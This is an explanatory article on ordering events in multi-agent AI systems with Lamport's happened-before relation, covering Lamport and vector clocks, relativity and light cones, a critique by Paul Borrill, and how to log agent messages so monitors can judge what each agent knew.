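# Ordering the actions of many AI agents without a shared clock: Lamport's happened-before relation in logging, coordination and attribution

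## Agents, messages and Lamport's happened-before relation

The happened-before relation orders events in a distributed system, which is a set of programs that run separately and communicate by messages. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined it in 1978. It needs no clock. Event a happened before event b if a chain of local steps and messages leads from a to b. If no chain leads from either event to the other, the relation leaves them unordered, even if an accurate clock would show that they occurred an hour apart.

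Programmers found many uses for the happened-before relation, and *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* (Schwarz and Mattern, 1992) lists debugging, deadlock detection and the recovery of distributed databases among them. AI agents that work in parallel raise the same problem of ordering events, and some designers have returned to Lamport's solution. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different owners. The protocol orders events in its evidence log with a Lamport-style logical clock and reserves physical time for deadlines such as timeouts.

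### Agents and their logs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and then uses the results. A multi-agent system has several agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models such a system as a finite set of agents, a shared memory and a registry of tools. Each agent carries out a sequence of operations. Real deployments are more complicated than this model, and Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, list planners, specialised agents, retrieval systems, business workflows and human approval points as parts of a single application, which may run on machines in several regions.

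Language models are probabilistic, so an operator cannot work out from the code alone what a system built on them did in a given run. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (Foldvik, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to capture events in an execution log for later inspection and replay. An oversight log is an execution log used by a monitor, a person or program outside the agents that judges their conduct from logged events. Typically each agent and tool server writes its own records, and a collector merges them. The merged log then needs an order, and the obvious choice is to sort by timestamp.

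### Three agents and a merge

A small example shows what is at stake. An orchestrator O hands out work, a tester T runs tests on a patch (a proposed change to some code), and a committer C merges patches into the main version. Seven events occur:

- o1: O sends a patch to T.
- t1: T receives the patch.
- t2: T sends "passed" to C.
- c1: C receives "passed".
- t3: T finds a failure in a further test and sends C a report of it.
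- c2: C merges the patch.
- c3: C receives the failure report.

The example is simplified from one in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026). The original also has a security reviewer and a separate merge proposal from the orchestrator.

Suppose T sends the failure report one second before C merges, and the report takes three seconds to arrive. In a log sorted by time, the failure appears above the merge, so a reader will conclude that C ignored a warning, even though C had not yet received it. Bollig draws the same contrast. A monitor with a log in order of sending would see the failure first and block the merge, but C would go ahead because it checks only what has reached it.

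### Why sorting by timestamp goes wrong

The timestamps in that story were accurate. The mistake was assuming that C had information about an event just because the event happened earlier. Timestamps are often wrong too, and sorting a log by them can then put an effect before its cause.

Event t2 is the sending of "passed", and c1 is its receipt. If T's clock is two seconds ahead of C's and the message takes half a second to arrive, T may stamp the sending 12:00:10.0 and C will then stamp the receipt 12:00:08.5. In the log sorted by timestamp, C appears to receive the test result before T sends it.

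Errors of this size are common. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, most computer clocks keep time to within about 50 parts per million, which allows a drift of about four seconds a day. Computers correct the drift over the network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). In good conditions this brings two clocks to within a few milliseconds of each other, but the error can be much larger. Even with synchronised clocks, a reply can carry an earlier time than the message it answers. A correction can also set a clock back, so that one machine's own timestamps run out of order.

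Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. That figure is a poor guide to a well-run data centre today because it is old and comes from public web servers, but large errors still occur. Paice (2026), in *Opentelemetry*, describes a 56.5-millisecond transaction that appeared in a trace viewer to take over 26 seconds because one machine's clock was off by about that much. The viewer had a setting to correct the display using a field in each record that names the parent operation, so a recorded causal link compensates for the bad clock.

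Delay and buffering cause similar errors when a log orders records by arrival. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log for its cloud services, covers several services for AI agents, and AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* says that events "don't appear in any specific order". CloudTrail delivers records in batches, usually every five minutes, according to the accepted answer to a user's question, *Why Does CloudTrail Take 10-15 Minutes to Log IAM User ConsoleLogin Failures?* If T's records are held in a batch while C's go straight to the collector, a log ordered by arrival will show the merge before the test result that permitted it.

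Heinzl and Nissl show that timestamps can settle which of two events came first if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' maximum errors. If both clocks are accurate to within ten milliseconds, a gap of more than twenty milliseconds is enough. Agents often take seconds over a step, so many pairs of events will meet this condition. But the comparison gives only the order in time, and monitoring usually requires knowing which events could have led to which others. Foldvik shows that the causal structure cannot be recovered from times alone, using an example in which two different causal patterns among the same four events produce exactly the same sequence. Foldvik recommends having agents record causal links as they run, since a later reader can only guess at them.

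### Lamport's three rules

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines "happened before" without using physical time, although most people would say that a happened before b if a happened at an earlier time. Lamport leaves physical time out because a system can only meet a specification written in terms of events observable inside it, and any clocks inside it are imperfect.

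An event is one logged step of an agent, which can be a local action, the sending of a message or the receipt of one. A process is anything whose events form a single sequence, such as an agent thread, a tool server or a memory store. Lamport notes that even a single computer counts as a distributed system if one treats its memory units and input-output channels as separate processes. An agent that runs two tool calls in parallel has no single sequence of events. The Cambridge notes handle such cases by modelling each thread separately.

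The happened-before relation, written →, is then the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

1. **Local order.** If one process contains both events and a stands earlier in its sequence than b, then a → b.
2. **Messages.** If one process sends a message at event a and another process receives it at event b, then a → b.
3. **Chaining.** If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Because happened-before is the smallest relation that satisfies the rules, it contains only the pairs that the rules put there, so one can prove that two events are unordered by checking that no chain connects them. Lamport also assumes that no event happens before itself, which makes the relation a partial order, in which some pairs are ordered and others are not. The rules still work when messages arrive out of order, provided each receipt can be matched to the right sending. In the Cambridge notes, every message carries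 the sender's identity and a sequence number for this purpose.

The designer decides what counts as an event. Lamport gives the example of receiving a message, which could mean the moment a computer sets an interrupt bit or the moment it runs the program that handles the interrupt. For an AI agent, receipt could mean the moment a message enters a queue or the later moment when the software puts it into the model's input. If the log counts arrival in the queue as receipt, a report can precede a decision under the happened-before relation even though the model had not read the report when it decided. Logging the moment the message enters the model's input is therefore better for judging what an agent knew.

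### Concurrent events and the causal past

Two distinct events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. By the rules alone, the failure report (t3) and the merge (c2) are concurrent. T does nothing after t3, so the only step onward from t3 is its message, which arrives at c3, C's last event. Chains from t3 therefore reach only c3, so t3 did not happen before c2. C's local order leads from c2 only to c3, and C never sends a message to T, so c2 did not happen before t3 either.

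The argument doesn't use timestamps. The answer would be the same whether T found the failure a second or ten minutes before the merge, as long as the report arrived after c2. Events that are "concurrent" in this sense can therefore occur at different times.

Concurrency is also not transitive, unlike simultaneity in everyday speech. The failure report, t3, is concurrent with both the receipt of "passed", c1, and the merge, c2. Yet c1 happened before c2, because c1 is the earlier step in C. Lamport's paper contains the same pattern, with two successive events in one process that are both concurrent with a single event in another, and Schwarz and Mattern state the general result. Nobody can therefore divide a log into successive moments by grouping concurrent events, because t3 would belong with both c1 and c2, which have a definite order.

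The seven events in the example form 21 pairs, and the rules order all but two of them. The unordered pairs are t3 with c1 and t3 with c2.

Lamport also reads a → b as meaning that a can causally affect b, and this reading makes the relation useful for oversight. Schwarz and Mattern prefer the name "causality relation", because an event can come later in real time than another without being causally related to it. All the events that happened before a given event make up its causal past, and only they could have influenced it through recorded messages. (Schwarz and Mattern's "causal history" is the same set plus the event itself.) The causal past of the merge c2 consists of o1, t1, t2 and c1, and doesn't include the failure report. Until c3, C could know at most what T had planned for its later work.

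If one action happened before another, it could have influenced the later action but did not necessarily cause it. For example, C might have merged the patch whatever T sent, even though t2 is in the causal past of c2. We can draw a firmer conclusion when a did not happen before b. In that case, a had no influence on b, provided that the log contains every message and every record in it is true.

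### Where the relation came from

The idea grew out of the problem of keeping copies of a database consistent. Johnson and Thomas (1975), in *The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases*, wanted to keep a list of user accounts at several sites of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Any site could change an entry, and the changes might reach different sites in different orders. Johnson and Thomas labeled each change with a time and the site where it began. Every site kept the change with the latest time, and an arbitrary ranking of the sites broke ties, so all the copies ended up the same.

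They acknowledged that a user could set a value at one site, set a new value at another, and later find that the system had kept the old value because the second site's clock was behind. They wrote that better clocks would make this rare, but its probability could never be zero.

Lamport came across Johnson and Thomas's note in 1975. In a later commentary on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), he says his "visceral understanding of special relativity" showed him what they were trying to do. In relativity, observers can disagree about which of two events came first, but they share a partial order in which one event precedes another if the first can affect the second. Lamport saw that timestamps should produce a single sequence that agrees with the causal order, and that Johnson and Thomas's algorithm did not always do so. In *Violating causality* (Thomas,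 2017), he says the same kind of partial order was there "in distributed systems everywhere". His commentary says Johnson and Thomas "didn't understand exactly what they were doing", but the 1978 paper credits them with both the use of timestamps and the concept of the anomaly.

Relativity orders events by the signals that could pass between them. Lamport changed this to count only the messages that processes actually sent. His reason, which suits an auditor well, was that one should be able to tell whether a system performed correctly from the events that occurred, without knowing which others could have occurred.

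### Logging, coordination and attribution

People who run multi-agent systems need an order of events for logging, coordination and attribution. A log should not mislead a monitor who reads it. For the merge, it should never list c1 before t2, and it should show that t3 and c2 are concurrent.

Coordination concerns the rules by which agents decide when to act. It was Lamport's purpose in his 1978 paper, where he used the happened-before relation to build a single sequence of commands that all processes could follow. He has since complained that hardly anyone remembers that part of the paper. In the example, C's rule was to merge once "passed" had arrived. C followed the rule and still merged a faulty patch. Causal order does not show whether the rule should have required C to wait for further tests.

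When something goes wrong, an investigator has to trace the outcome back to the agents that contributed to it. Sharma and Shah want operators to be able to reconstruct the whole chain from a person's objective to its effect in the world. The causal past of c2 narrows the search to four events and rules out the failure report as an influence on the merge. But within those four, the happened-before relation does not distinguish T's "passed", which turned out to be premature, from T's receipt of the patch.

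## What relativity implies for agents that are far apart

In the merge example, the failure report took three seconds to get from the tester T to the committer C. A better network would have delivered it sooner, but none could have delivered it instantly, because no signal travels faster than light. That limit is central to special relativity, which gave Lamport his idea. The theory implies that some pairs of events cannot affect each other, and that observers in relative motion can disagree about which event in such a pair came first.

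### Light cones

In physics, an event is a point in space at a single instant, and a short step in an agent's log is close enough to treat as one. An event's future light cone contains every event that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. Its past light cone contains every event that could have sent such a signal to it. The name comes from diagrams that plot space against time, where light spreading from a point traces a cone.

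Many events lie in neither cone. Lobo (2007), in *Nature of time and causality in Physics*, calls this region "elsewhere" and gives the example of two space stations. An observer on station A sees through a telescope that an asteroid is heading for station B and sends a warning, which arrives after the collision. The collision lies in the elsewhere region of the moment when the observer saw the asteroid, so even a warning sent at that moment at the speed of light would have arrived too late.

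A short calculation shows whether two events can affect each other. Matherat and Jaekel (2011), in *Relativistic Causality and Clockless Circuits*, define the interval between them as

I = c²Δt² − Δx²

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between the events and Δx is the distance. If I is positive, a signal slower than light can get from the earlier event to the later one. If I is zero, only light can, and if I is negative, nothing can. Observers in relative motion measure different times and distances, but they all calculate the same I.

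### Two data centres 4,000 km apart

Suppose T and C run in data centres 4,000 km apart and, by clocks on the ground, T finds the failure 5 ms before C merges the patch. Light takes 13.3 ms to travel that distance. In 5 ms it travels about 1,500 km, so the interval is 1,500² − 4,000², or about −13.75 million square kilometres. No message about the failure could have reached C before the merge, over any network, and the merge could not have affected what T found.

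Observers can disagree about the order of two such events because light has the same speed for all of them. Lobo describes a satellite that sits midway between two stations and receives a signal from each at the same moment. A second satellite passes the midpoint just as the signals leave, moving towards station B, so it meets B's signal first. Both signals travelled at the same speed from equally distant sources, so an observer on the moving satellite must conclude that B sent first, while an observer on the stationary satellite concludes that the stations sent at the same time. Both observers have allowed for the light's travel time, and neither is mistaken.

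For an observer moving at speed v along the line from T to C, the time between the two events is

Δt′ = (Δt − vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The square root is positive, so the order depends only on the sign of the numerator. Here the numerator is 5 ms − (v/c) × 13.3 ms, which reaches zero at v = 0.375c. An observer moving faster than that would put the merge first. At half the speed of light, the merge comes 1.9 ms before the failure.

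If C instead merges 20 ms after T finds the failure, the top line becomes 20 ms minus v/c times 13.3 ms, which stays positive for any observer moving slower than light. All observers therefore agree on the order of two events if one could have affected the other, and can disagree only if light could not have travelled between them.

### Why one shared time works on Earth

Anyone overseeing data centres would move far more slowly than 0.375c. Even a satellite in low orbit moves at only about 7.5 km/s, or one forty-thousandth of the speed of light. For an observer on board, the 5 ms gap between the failure and the merge changes by vΔx/c², which is about 0.33 microseconds. The satellite's motion could reverse the order of the two events only if they were less than about 0.33 microseconds apart by ground clocks. Even in good conditions, NTP leaves errors of a few milliseconds, thousands of times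 larger than that.

The shift vΔx/c² is the light delay Δx/c multiplied by v/c, so for slow observers the disagreement is a tiny fraction of the delay at any distance. When Mars is at its farthest from Earth, a signal between them takes 22 minutes, while the shift for an observer moving at 30 km/s along the line between them is about 0.13 seconds.

Relativity rules out a universal "now" that every observer must accept, but people can still agree to use one. Lobo gives the standard method, in which clock A sends a signal at time t₁, clock B reflects it, and it returns to A at t₂. The reflection is assigned the time halfway between, ½(t₁ + t₂). For our data centres, a signal that leaves at zero returns after 26.7 ms, so the reflection is assigned a time of 13.3 ms. NTP uses a similar calculation, and unequal delays on the outward and return routes cause some of its errors.

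Engineers can also calculate how motion and gravity affect a clock. Weaker gravity at their altitude makes the clocks on GPS satellites tick faster than ground clocks, while their speed makes them tick slower. Lobo reports that the measured rates agree with the combined prediction. A fleet of agents on Earth can therefore adopt one time scale, such as Coordinated Universal Time, and the relativity of simultaneity is no practical reason to avoid doing so. The agents' clocks will still have ordinary errors, and some databases, such as Google's Spanner, track these errors.

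### Delay is the real constraint

Relativity affects a fleet mainly by setting a minimum delay for messages between agents. The figures below are distance divided by the speed of light. Actual delays on Earth are longer because light in optical fibre travels at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and real routes are rarely straight.

| One-way route | Distance | Light in a vacuum | Light in fibre |
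|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two data centres | 4,000 km | 13.3 ms | about 20 ms |
| To the far side of the Earth, along the surface | 20,000 km | 67 ms | about 100 ms |
| Earth to Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 s | – |
| Earth to Mars at its nearest | about 55 million km | 3 min | – |
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | about 401 million km | 22 min | – |

Such delays matter when they are not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process, which is Lamport's criterion for calling a system distributed. A fast chip can meet this criterion, since light covers only 30 cm in a nanosecond. Matherat and Jaekel came to relativity through this problem in the design of clockless circuits. They favour circuits that work correctly however long the signals take, and point out that observers may measure different delays between the sending and receipt of a signal but will always agree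 on which came first.

At the other extreme, if an AI agent takes two seconds over a step, light delay across the Earth is a small part of that time. Its information is out of date mostly because of queues, batching and the model's running time. Light delay would account for 13 ms of the three seconds that T's failure report took, less than half a per cent, and engineers could have removed much of the rest.

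If an agent on the Moon asked a supervisor on Earth a question, the answer would take at least 2.6 seconds to arrive, about as long as one of the agent's steps. From Mars, the round trip would take between 6 and 45 minutes, so an agent there could not wait for approval of anything urgent. Every instruction it received would be based on information about Mars that was at least one round trip old.

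Delay also makes agents act concurrently. Landers and Kramer (2026) illustrate this in *Light Cone Consistency* with two nodes three time steps apart. Both have seen the same message, and each sends a new one before the other's can arrive, so neither new message takes account of the other. Landers and Kramer say that distance forces concurrency. That is literally true between planets, but on Earth a slow queue between two machines in the same building has the same effect.

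### Causal past and light cone

An event's causal past in Lamport's relation corresponds to its past light cone in relativity, and concurrent events correspond to events outside each other's light cones. Matherat and Jaekel call such events "contemporary" and show that an outcome cannot depend on the order of two contemporary actions, because they have no order in time.

Schwarz and Mattern extend the comparison to vector time, which gives each event a list of counts, one per process, showing how many of that process's events could have affected it. They find its mathematical structure similar to that of the space-time Hermann Minkowski described in 1908, with causal histories corresponding to light cones.

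C's merge, for example, could reflect one event from the orchestrator O, two from T and two from C, counting the merge itself, so its list is (1, 2, 2). Schwarz and Mattern also imagine an "omniscient" observer who learns of every event the instant it occurs. At the time of the merge, that observer's list would be (1, 3, 2). It includes one more event, T's discovery of the failure, which C had not yet heard about.

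No real monitor can be omniscient in this sense, because instant knowledge would need signals faster than light. The phrase "the instant it occurs" also assumes some convention about simultaneity. The omniscient list is still a useful standard of comparison. Schwarz and Mattern note that each process's own list is the best approximation to it that the process could get from inside the system. It would be unfair to judge C against (1, 3, 2) when C could have had only (1, 2, 2).

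Changing observers in relativity has a counterpart in Lamport's diagram of the processes. He draws lines across the diagram to join equal readings of the processes' logical clocks, which are counters that need not keep real time. He then straightens the lines, which moves events up or down the page but leaves every message and causal link intact. He says that without physical clocks, nobody can decide which drawing is better.

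### Signals that could be sent and messages that were

The analogy is limited because Lamport's relation links events in different processes only through messages that were actually sent. Two agents in the same rack come within each other's light cones after a few nanoseconds, but if they never communicate, even indirectly, every event in one remains concurrent with every event in the other.

In the original merge example, T sent the failure report one second before C merged. A light signal would have crossed the 4,000 km between them with about 987 ms to spare. The failure was therefore well inside the merge's past light cone, but it was not in the merge's causal past. A faster channel could have warned C before it merged, but the message T sent did not.

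An investigator can use both happened-before and light cones. If two events lie outside each other's light cones, neither influenced the other, even through a channel that the log does not record. Happened-before cannot rule out unrecorded influence, because it covers only recorded messages. On Earth, however, light can reach anywhere on the surface within about 67 ms, so the light-cone test can rule out influence only between events closer together in time than that, and only if the clocks are accurate enough to measure the gap. The test will seldom help with agents that take seconds over each step.

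Light delay is more useful for catching bad records. If a log shows C receiving a message 5 ms after T sent it from 4,000 km away, at least one clock or record must be wrong.

### Correctness without a global clock

Relativity also affects the definition of correct behavior for shared data. Linearizability, a widely accepted standard, requires each operation on a shared object to appear to take effect at one instant between its start and its end. The usual definition puts all starts and ends in a single time order, which effectively assumes a global clock. Computer scientists have therefore defined a relativistic linearizability that uses causal relations instead.

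The new definition keeps locality, meaning that a collection of shared objects meets the standard if and only if each object meets it separately. A team could therefore check its agents' task queue and code repository one at a time and know that the two were correct together. Standard causal consistency, a weaker rule that also needs no global clock, does not guarantee this.

The older definition causes few problems for a fleet on Earth, since observers disagree by a microsecond or so at most. Somebody still has to choose a single order for concurrent operations. Landers and Kramer compare such an order to a "preferred frame", which imposes one observer's view of simultaneity on everyone, and argue that a system needs a serializer to produce it.

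### Borrill's critique

In *Lamport's Arrow of Time*, Paul Borrill (2026) says he thinks Lamport took too little from physics: "Lamport removed the clock but retained the arrow." The arrow is the assumption that influence runs only forwards, from sender to receiver, and never returns to its starting point. Borrill says that treating this assumption as a fact about nature is a category mistake, Gilbert Ryle's term for putting something in the wrong logical class. In Borrill's view, happened-before describes what one process could have known about another, and computer scientists have mistaken it for the causal structure of the world.

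Borrill's evidence comes partly from quantum physics. In a device called the quantum switch, the state of one particle controls whether operation A comes before or after operation B. When that particle is in a superposition of both states, neither order holds. Several groups have done this in the laboratory with photons. Borrill concludes that Lamport's clocks are inapplicable in principle to such systems, and proposes to base correctness on mutual information. This measures how much we can learn about one system by observing the other, and it is the same in both directions.

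Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, applies the argument to distributed computing's impossibility theorems. According to one of them, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the working processes reach agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one process may fail. Borrill accepts the proofs but says they apply only to systems built on one-way messages. He would replace these messages with transactions that either complete for both parties or leave both unchanged.

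Borrill (2026), in *Background and Intellectual Development*, says that attempts to create a "simultaneity plane" across data centres, such as Spanner's use of GPS receivers and atomic clocks, are unsound in principle because no such plane physically exists.

### Is happened-before stronger than relativity permits?

Borrill's most direct claim against Lamport is that Lamport makes a stronger assumption than relativity permits. According to Borrill, Lamport assumes that all observers agree on which events are causally related and in which direction, but observers in relativity disagree about the order of some events.

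In special relativity, all observers agree on the order of any two events that Lamport's relation orders. Suppose a → b. A chain of local steps and messages then leads from a to b. No message outruns light, so each receipt lies in the future light cone of its sending. Each step of a process at one place also lies in the future light cone of the step before it. Matherat and Jaekel show that this relation is transitive, so b must lie in the future light cone of a, and every observer will agree that a came first. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if no signal could connect them. No chain of messages can connect such events either, so Lamport's relation leaves them unordered.

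Happened-before is the weaker relation. It orders only some of the pairs of events that relativity orders, because many signals that could have been sent never were. The proof holds for agents on Mars as well as in a data centre, but it requires every process to be a true sequence, in which each step could have affected the next. If a designer treats agents at several sites as one process and orders their steps by timestamp, some steps may end up in an order that relativity does not support.

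Borrill is also inconsistent about what he is attacking. *Lamport's Arrow of Time* describes the assumption as a partial order on which all observers agree, and relativity does provide such an order. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* describes it as a total order that everyone could agree on with good enough clocks. Such an order would conflict with relativity, but Lamport rejects it in his introduction, where he says it is sometimes impossible to say which of two events occurred first. He later constructs a total order by breaking ties arbitrarily, but says that it is not unique and that the events determine only the partial order.

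Borrill's case is stronger in general relativity, because some solutions of its equations contain closed timelike curves, which are paths through space-time that return to their own past. An order without loops would be impossible there. Lobo urges great caution about these solutions because they produce paradoxes, and nobody running a fleet of agents will encounter such a curve.

Quantum experiments have put the order of two operations into superposition, but this result doesn't apply to an agent's log. The superposition lasts only while nothing records which operation came first, and a log makes such a record. Agents also exchange ordinary digital messages, which software can copy and store without disturbing them.

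Borrill is right that a shared time is only an approximation, but a disagreement of 0.33 microseconds over 4,000 km does not show that using one is unsound. Borrill himself says that timestamps will remain indispensable in engineering. He also argues that, beyond some point, sending causal information with each message takes fewer resources than synchronising clocks more tightly. That seems plausible, though he doesn't say where that point lies.

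Borrill's practical example actually supports Lamport. Over several years, Apple's iCloud left him with a 366 GB archive that had diverged from his main files and included 89 folders that survived only there. He blames software that forced a branching history into a single sequence and treated later versions as more correct. This is one user's diagnosis of his own files, but if it is right, the remedy is to keep the partial order that Lamport defined.

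### Lamport's replies and Borrill's commercial interest

Lamport's known replies date from 2016, ten years before these papers, and the only account of them is Borrill's. Lamport attended a talk Borrill gave in San Francisco that July, and his one substantive correction was that "a general theory of concurrency is not my goal". In the emails that followed, he called happened-before an "obvious corollary" of Minkowski's 1908 paper. He said the only difference was that happened-before considers messages that were sent, whereas Minkowski's relation considers messages that could have been sent.

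Light cones already have a past half and a future half, and observers agree on which is which. Counting only the messages sent removes pairs of events from the order but adds no direction to it, although Borrill takes that change to be the source of the arrow.

Lamport also asked how two people whose watches never communicated had arrived at a train station at nearly the same time, and what "nearly" could mean if time were not continuous. Borrill answered that both watches are surrounded by the same dense physical interactions, which keep their counts in step. According to Borrill's summary, Lamport thought that continuous time works well enough in practice and that formal reasoning is better used on mundane problems.

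Borrill has a commercial interest in the dispute. His papers carry the name of a company, DAEDAELUS, and he presents Open Atomic Ethernet, a networking design he helped develop, as the solution. Its links use the two-sided transactions he recommends in place of messages.

Relativity limits how well that remedy works over long distances. A signal between two data centres 4,000 km apart takes at least 13 ms to arrive. If the line fails during that time, the sender cannot determine whether the signal got through. Borrill acknowledges that the two ends of a broken link cannot notify each other of the break directly. His design sends the notification through a third node, which also takes time.

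## Recording causal order in an agent log

A monitor can use the happened-before relation only if the log holds enough information to work it out. Ordinary timestamps do not provide that information, so the software around the agents has to attach extra data to each message. Lamport's method attaches one number, and a vector clock attaches one number for each process. Both assume that the designer has already decided what counts as a process and an event, which takes some care for AI agents.

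### Choosing the processes

An agent that makes one model call at a time and carries its context forward is a process in Lamport's sense, because each step could have affected the next. Many orchestrators start sub-agents during a run and end them when their work is done. Schwarz and Mattern suggest treating such a process as silently present from the beginning, so that creating it amounts to sending it an activation message. In an agent log, spawning a sub-agent is then recorded as sending a message. The sub-agent's first event is receiving its instructions, and its last is sending back a result. Cancelling a sub-agent is also a message. Anything the sub-agent does before the cancellation arrives is concurrent with the decision to cancel, unless the orchestrator had already received a report of it when it decided.

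Each sub-agent needs its own identifier, which is never reused. Suppose sub-agent S logs five events and ends, and the orchestrator later starts another S whose count begins at one. Other agents have already recorded five events from S, so they will appear to have known about the new S's first event before it occurred.

Parallel tool calls break the assumption that an agent has a single sequence of events. *W&D* (2026), a paper on research agents, describes steps in which the model issues several calls, the environment runs them at the same time, and the agent gets back a set of results. The model writes the calls in some order, but their effects need not occur in that order.

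An agent's own transcript can hide the order in which its tool calls took effect. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* reports a test of the component that runs tool calls in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. The task had five dependent steps, from creating a database to switching on live traffic. The small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini put several calls into one turn in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the effects landed in a different order from the calls. The fastest call took effect first, so the test system sent live traffic to a database that did not yet exist. LangGraph still returned the results in the original call order every time, and the conversation history looked correct. The test simulated the tools' effects and delays, and equal delays produced no reordering, so the 22 trials show that the fault can occur but not how common it is in practice.

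A designer should therefore give each parallel call its own process, or treat the tool server that handles it as one. The agent's turn becomes one event that sends several messages, which Lamport's definition allows. Each effect is an event in another process, and the agent's receipt of each result is a separate event. If the five calls go to five servers, their effects are concurrent under Lamport's rules, which is correct because nothing made the traffic switch wait for the database. If they all go to one server, that server's sequence of events shows the order in which the effects occurred.

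If a tool keeps no state between calls, as with a calculator, it is better to treat each call as a separate process. Treating the calculator as a single process would put one agent's request in the causal past of the answer the next agent receives, although no information can pass from one to the other.

### Shared memory and the moment of receipt

Agents also influence each other through files, databases and memory stores. Schwarz and Mattern's model excludes shared memory, but a log can include these stores by treating each one as a process, as Lamport does with memory units. A write is then a message to the store, and a read is a request followed by a reply. If T writes a test result to a file and C later reads it, a chain of messages leads from T through the file to C, as if T had sent the result directly.

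The log should record a read and the write that follows it as separate events, because the model may spend seconds or minutes generating text between them. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory. While it drafts a flight booking, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books the 14th. With separate events, the change is not in the causal past of the booking. If the log instead records the whole operation as one event, placed in the store's sequence at the time of the write, the booking agent appears to have known the new date and ignored it.

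The designer must also decide how much of a store counts as one process. If the whole store is one process, then when an agent reads one file, every earlier write to the store enters its causal past, including writes to files it never opened. Treating each file as its own process avoids this but requires a counter for each file. The coarser choice adds influences that did not exist but never omits a real one, which makes it the safer error when a monitor is looking for possible causes, but a bad basis for blaming an agent.

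A message is received when its text enters the model's input, so its clock value has to stay in the queue with it until then. If C's software updated the clock as soon as the failure report reached the queue, the merge's timestamp could reflect a report that the model had not read.

### Lamport clocks

A Lamport clock is a counter that each process keeps for itself. A common version has two rules:

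1. For a local action or the sending of a message, the process adds one to its counter and gives the event the new value. A message carries the value of its sending.
2. On receiving a message, the process takes the larger of its own counter and the message's value, adds one, and gives the receipt that value.

Lamport states the rules more loosely, requiring only that the counter increase between successive events and, on receipt, exceed the value in the message. Either version guarantees Lamport's Clock Condition, that if a → b, then a has a lower value than b. The condition holds because the value rises with each local step and each message, and so rises along any chain of them.

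In the merge example, all the counters start at zero. O sends the patch, and this event, o1, gets the value 1. T's counter is still at zero when the patch arrives, so t1 gets 2. T then sends "passed", and this event, t2, gets 3. C receives that message at c1, which gets 4. T's next event, t3, also gets 4, since T has received no new message. C's merge gets 5. When the failure report arrives carrying a 4, C's counter is already at 5, so c3 gets 6.

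Two events, c1 and t3, share the value 4. Lamport breaks such ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes, which gives a total order. He also describes a version in which the ranking rotates with the clock value, so that the same process does not come first in every tie. With the ranking O, T, C, the log order is o1, t1, t2, t3, c1, c2, c3. No effect comes before its cause, which sorting by ordinary timestamps does not guarantee.

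The failure report (t3) still appears above the merge (c2) because t3 has the value 4 and c2 has 5. Changing the ranking would not change this order, since the two events are not tied. A reader who took a lower number to mean "happened before" would again wrongly conclude that C had ignored a warning.

The numbers assigned to concurrent events depend partly on how many events each process has already logged. If T had logged two more local steps before finding the failure, t3 would have been numbered 6 and placed after the merge, with no change in what either agent knew.

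Changing how the events are numbered cannot fix this. If a lower number always meant "happened before", concurrent events would need equal numbers. Since t3 is concurrent with both c1 and c2, all three would need the same number, but c1 and c2 are ordered and must have different numbers. This is Lamport's argument applied to the merge.

If event a has a lower Lamport value than event b, then b did not happen before a. If two different events have the same value, they are concurrent. One integer per event is enough for a log that only has to list causes before effects. According to lecture notes from Rutgers University, production systems rarely use Lamport clocks on their own, because most applications need to detect concurrency.

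### Vector clocks

A vector clock keeps a separate count for each process. The Rutgers notes credit Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern, who developed the idea independently in 1988, while Schwarz and Mattern trace earlier versions to database research at the start of that decade. The rules are:

1. Every process keeps a list with one entry per process, all starting at zero.
2. At each of its events, a process adds one to its own entry.
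3. A message carries a copy of the sender's whole list, including the count for the sending itself.
4. On receipt, after adding one to its own entry, the process compares the two lists entry by entry and keeps the larger number each time.

The merge example then has these values:

| Event | What happens | Lamport clock | Vector clock (O, T, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | O sends the patch to T | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
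| t1 | T receives the patch | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| t2 | T sends "passed" to C | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| c1 | C receives "passed" | 4 | (1, 2, 1) |
| t3 | T finds a failure and sends the report | 4 | (1, 3, 0) |
| c2 | C merges the patch | 5 | (1, 2, 2) |
| c3 | C receives the failure report | 6 | (1, 3, 3) |

At c1, for instance, C counts the receipt, which makes its own list (0, 0, 1). The message carries (1, 2, 0), and taking the larger entry in each position gives (1, 2, 1). O never sent C a message, but C now has a count for O's event because T passed the count on.

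A reader compares two events by checking their lists entry by entry. Event a happened before event b exactly when the lists differ and no entry in a's list is larger than the matching entry in b's. If each list has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other, the events are concurrent.

The list for t3 is (1, 3, 0) and the list for c2 is (1, 2, 2). T's entry is larger at t3 because C had not heard of T's third event when C merged, and C's entry is larger at c2 because T had never heard from C. The failure and the merge are therefore concurrent, which cannot be determined from their Lamport values of 4 and 5.

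A reader who knows which process each event belongs to can test for a causal link by comparing just one entry from each list. Event a, in process P, happened before event b, in another process, exactly when b's entry for P is at least as large as a's. The sending of "passed" was T's second event and the merge has a 2 for T, so t2 → c2. The failure was T's third event, so it was not in the merge's causal past. One entry is enough because any event linked to T's third event through recorded messages also has T's first two in its causal past.

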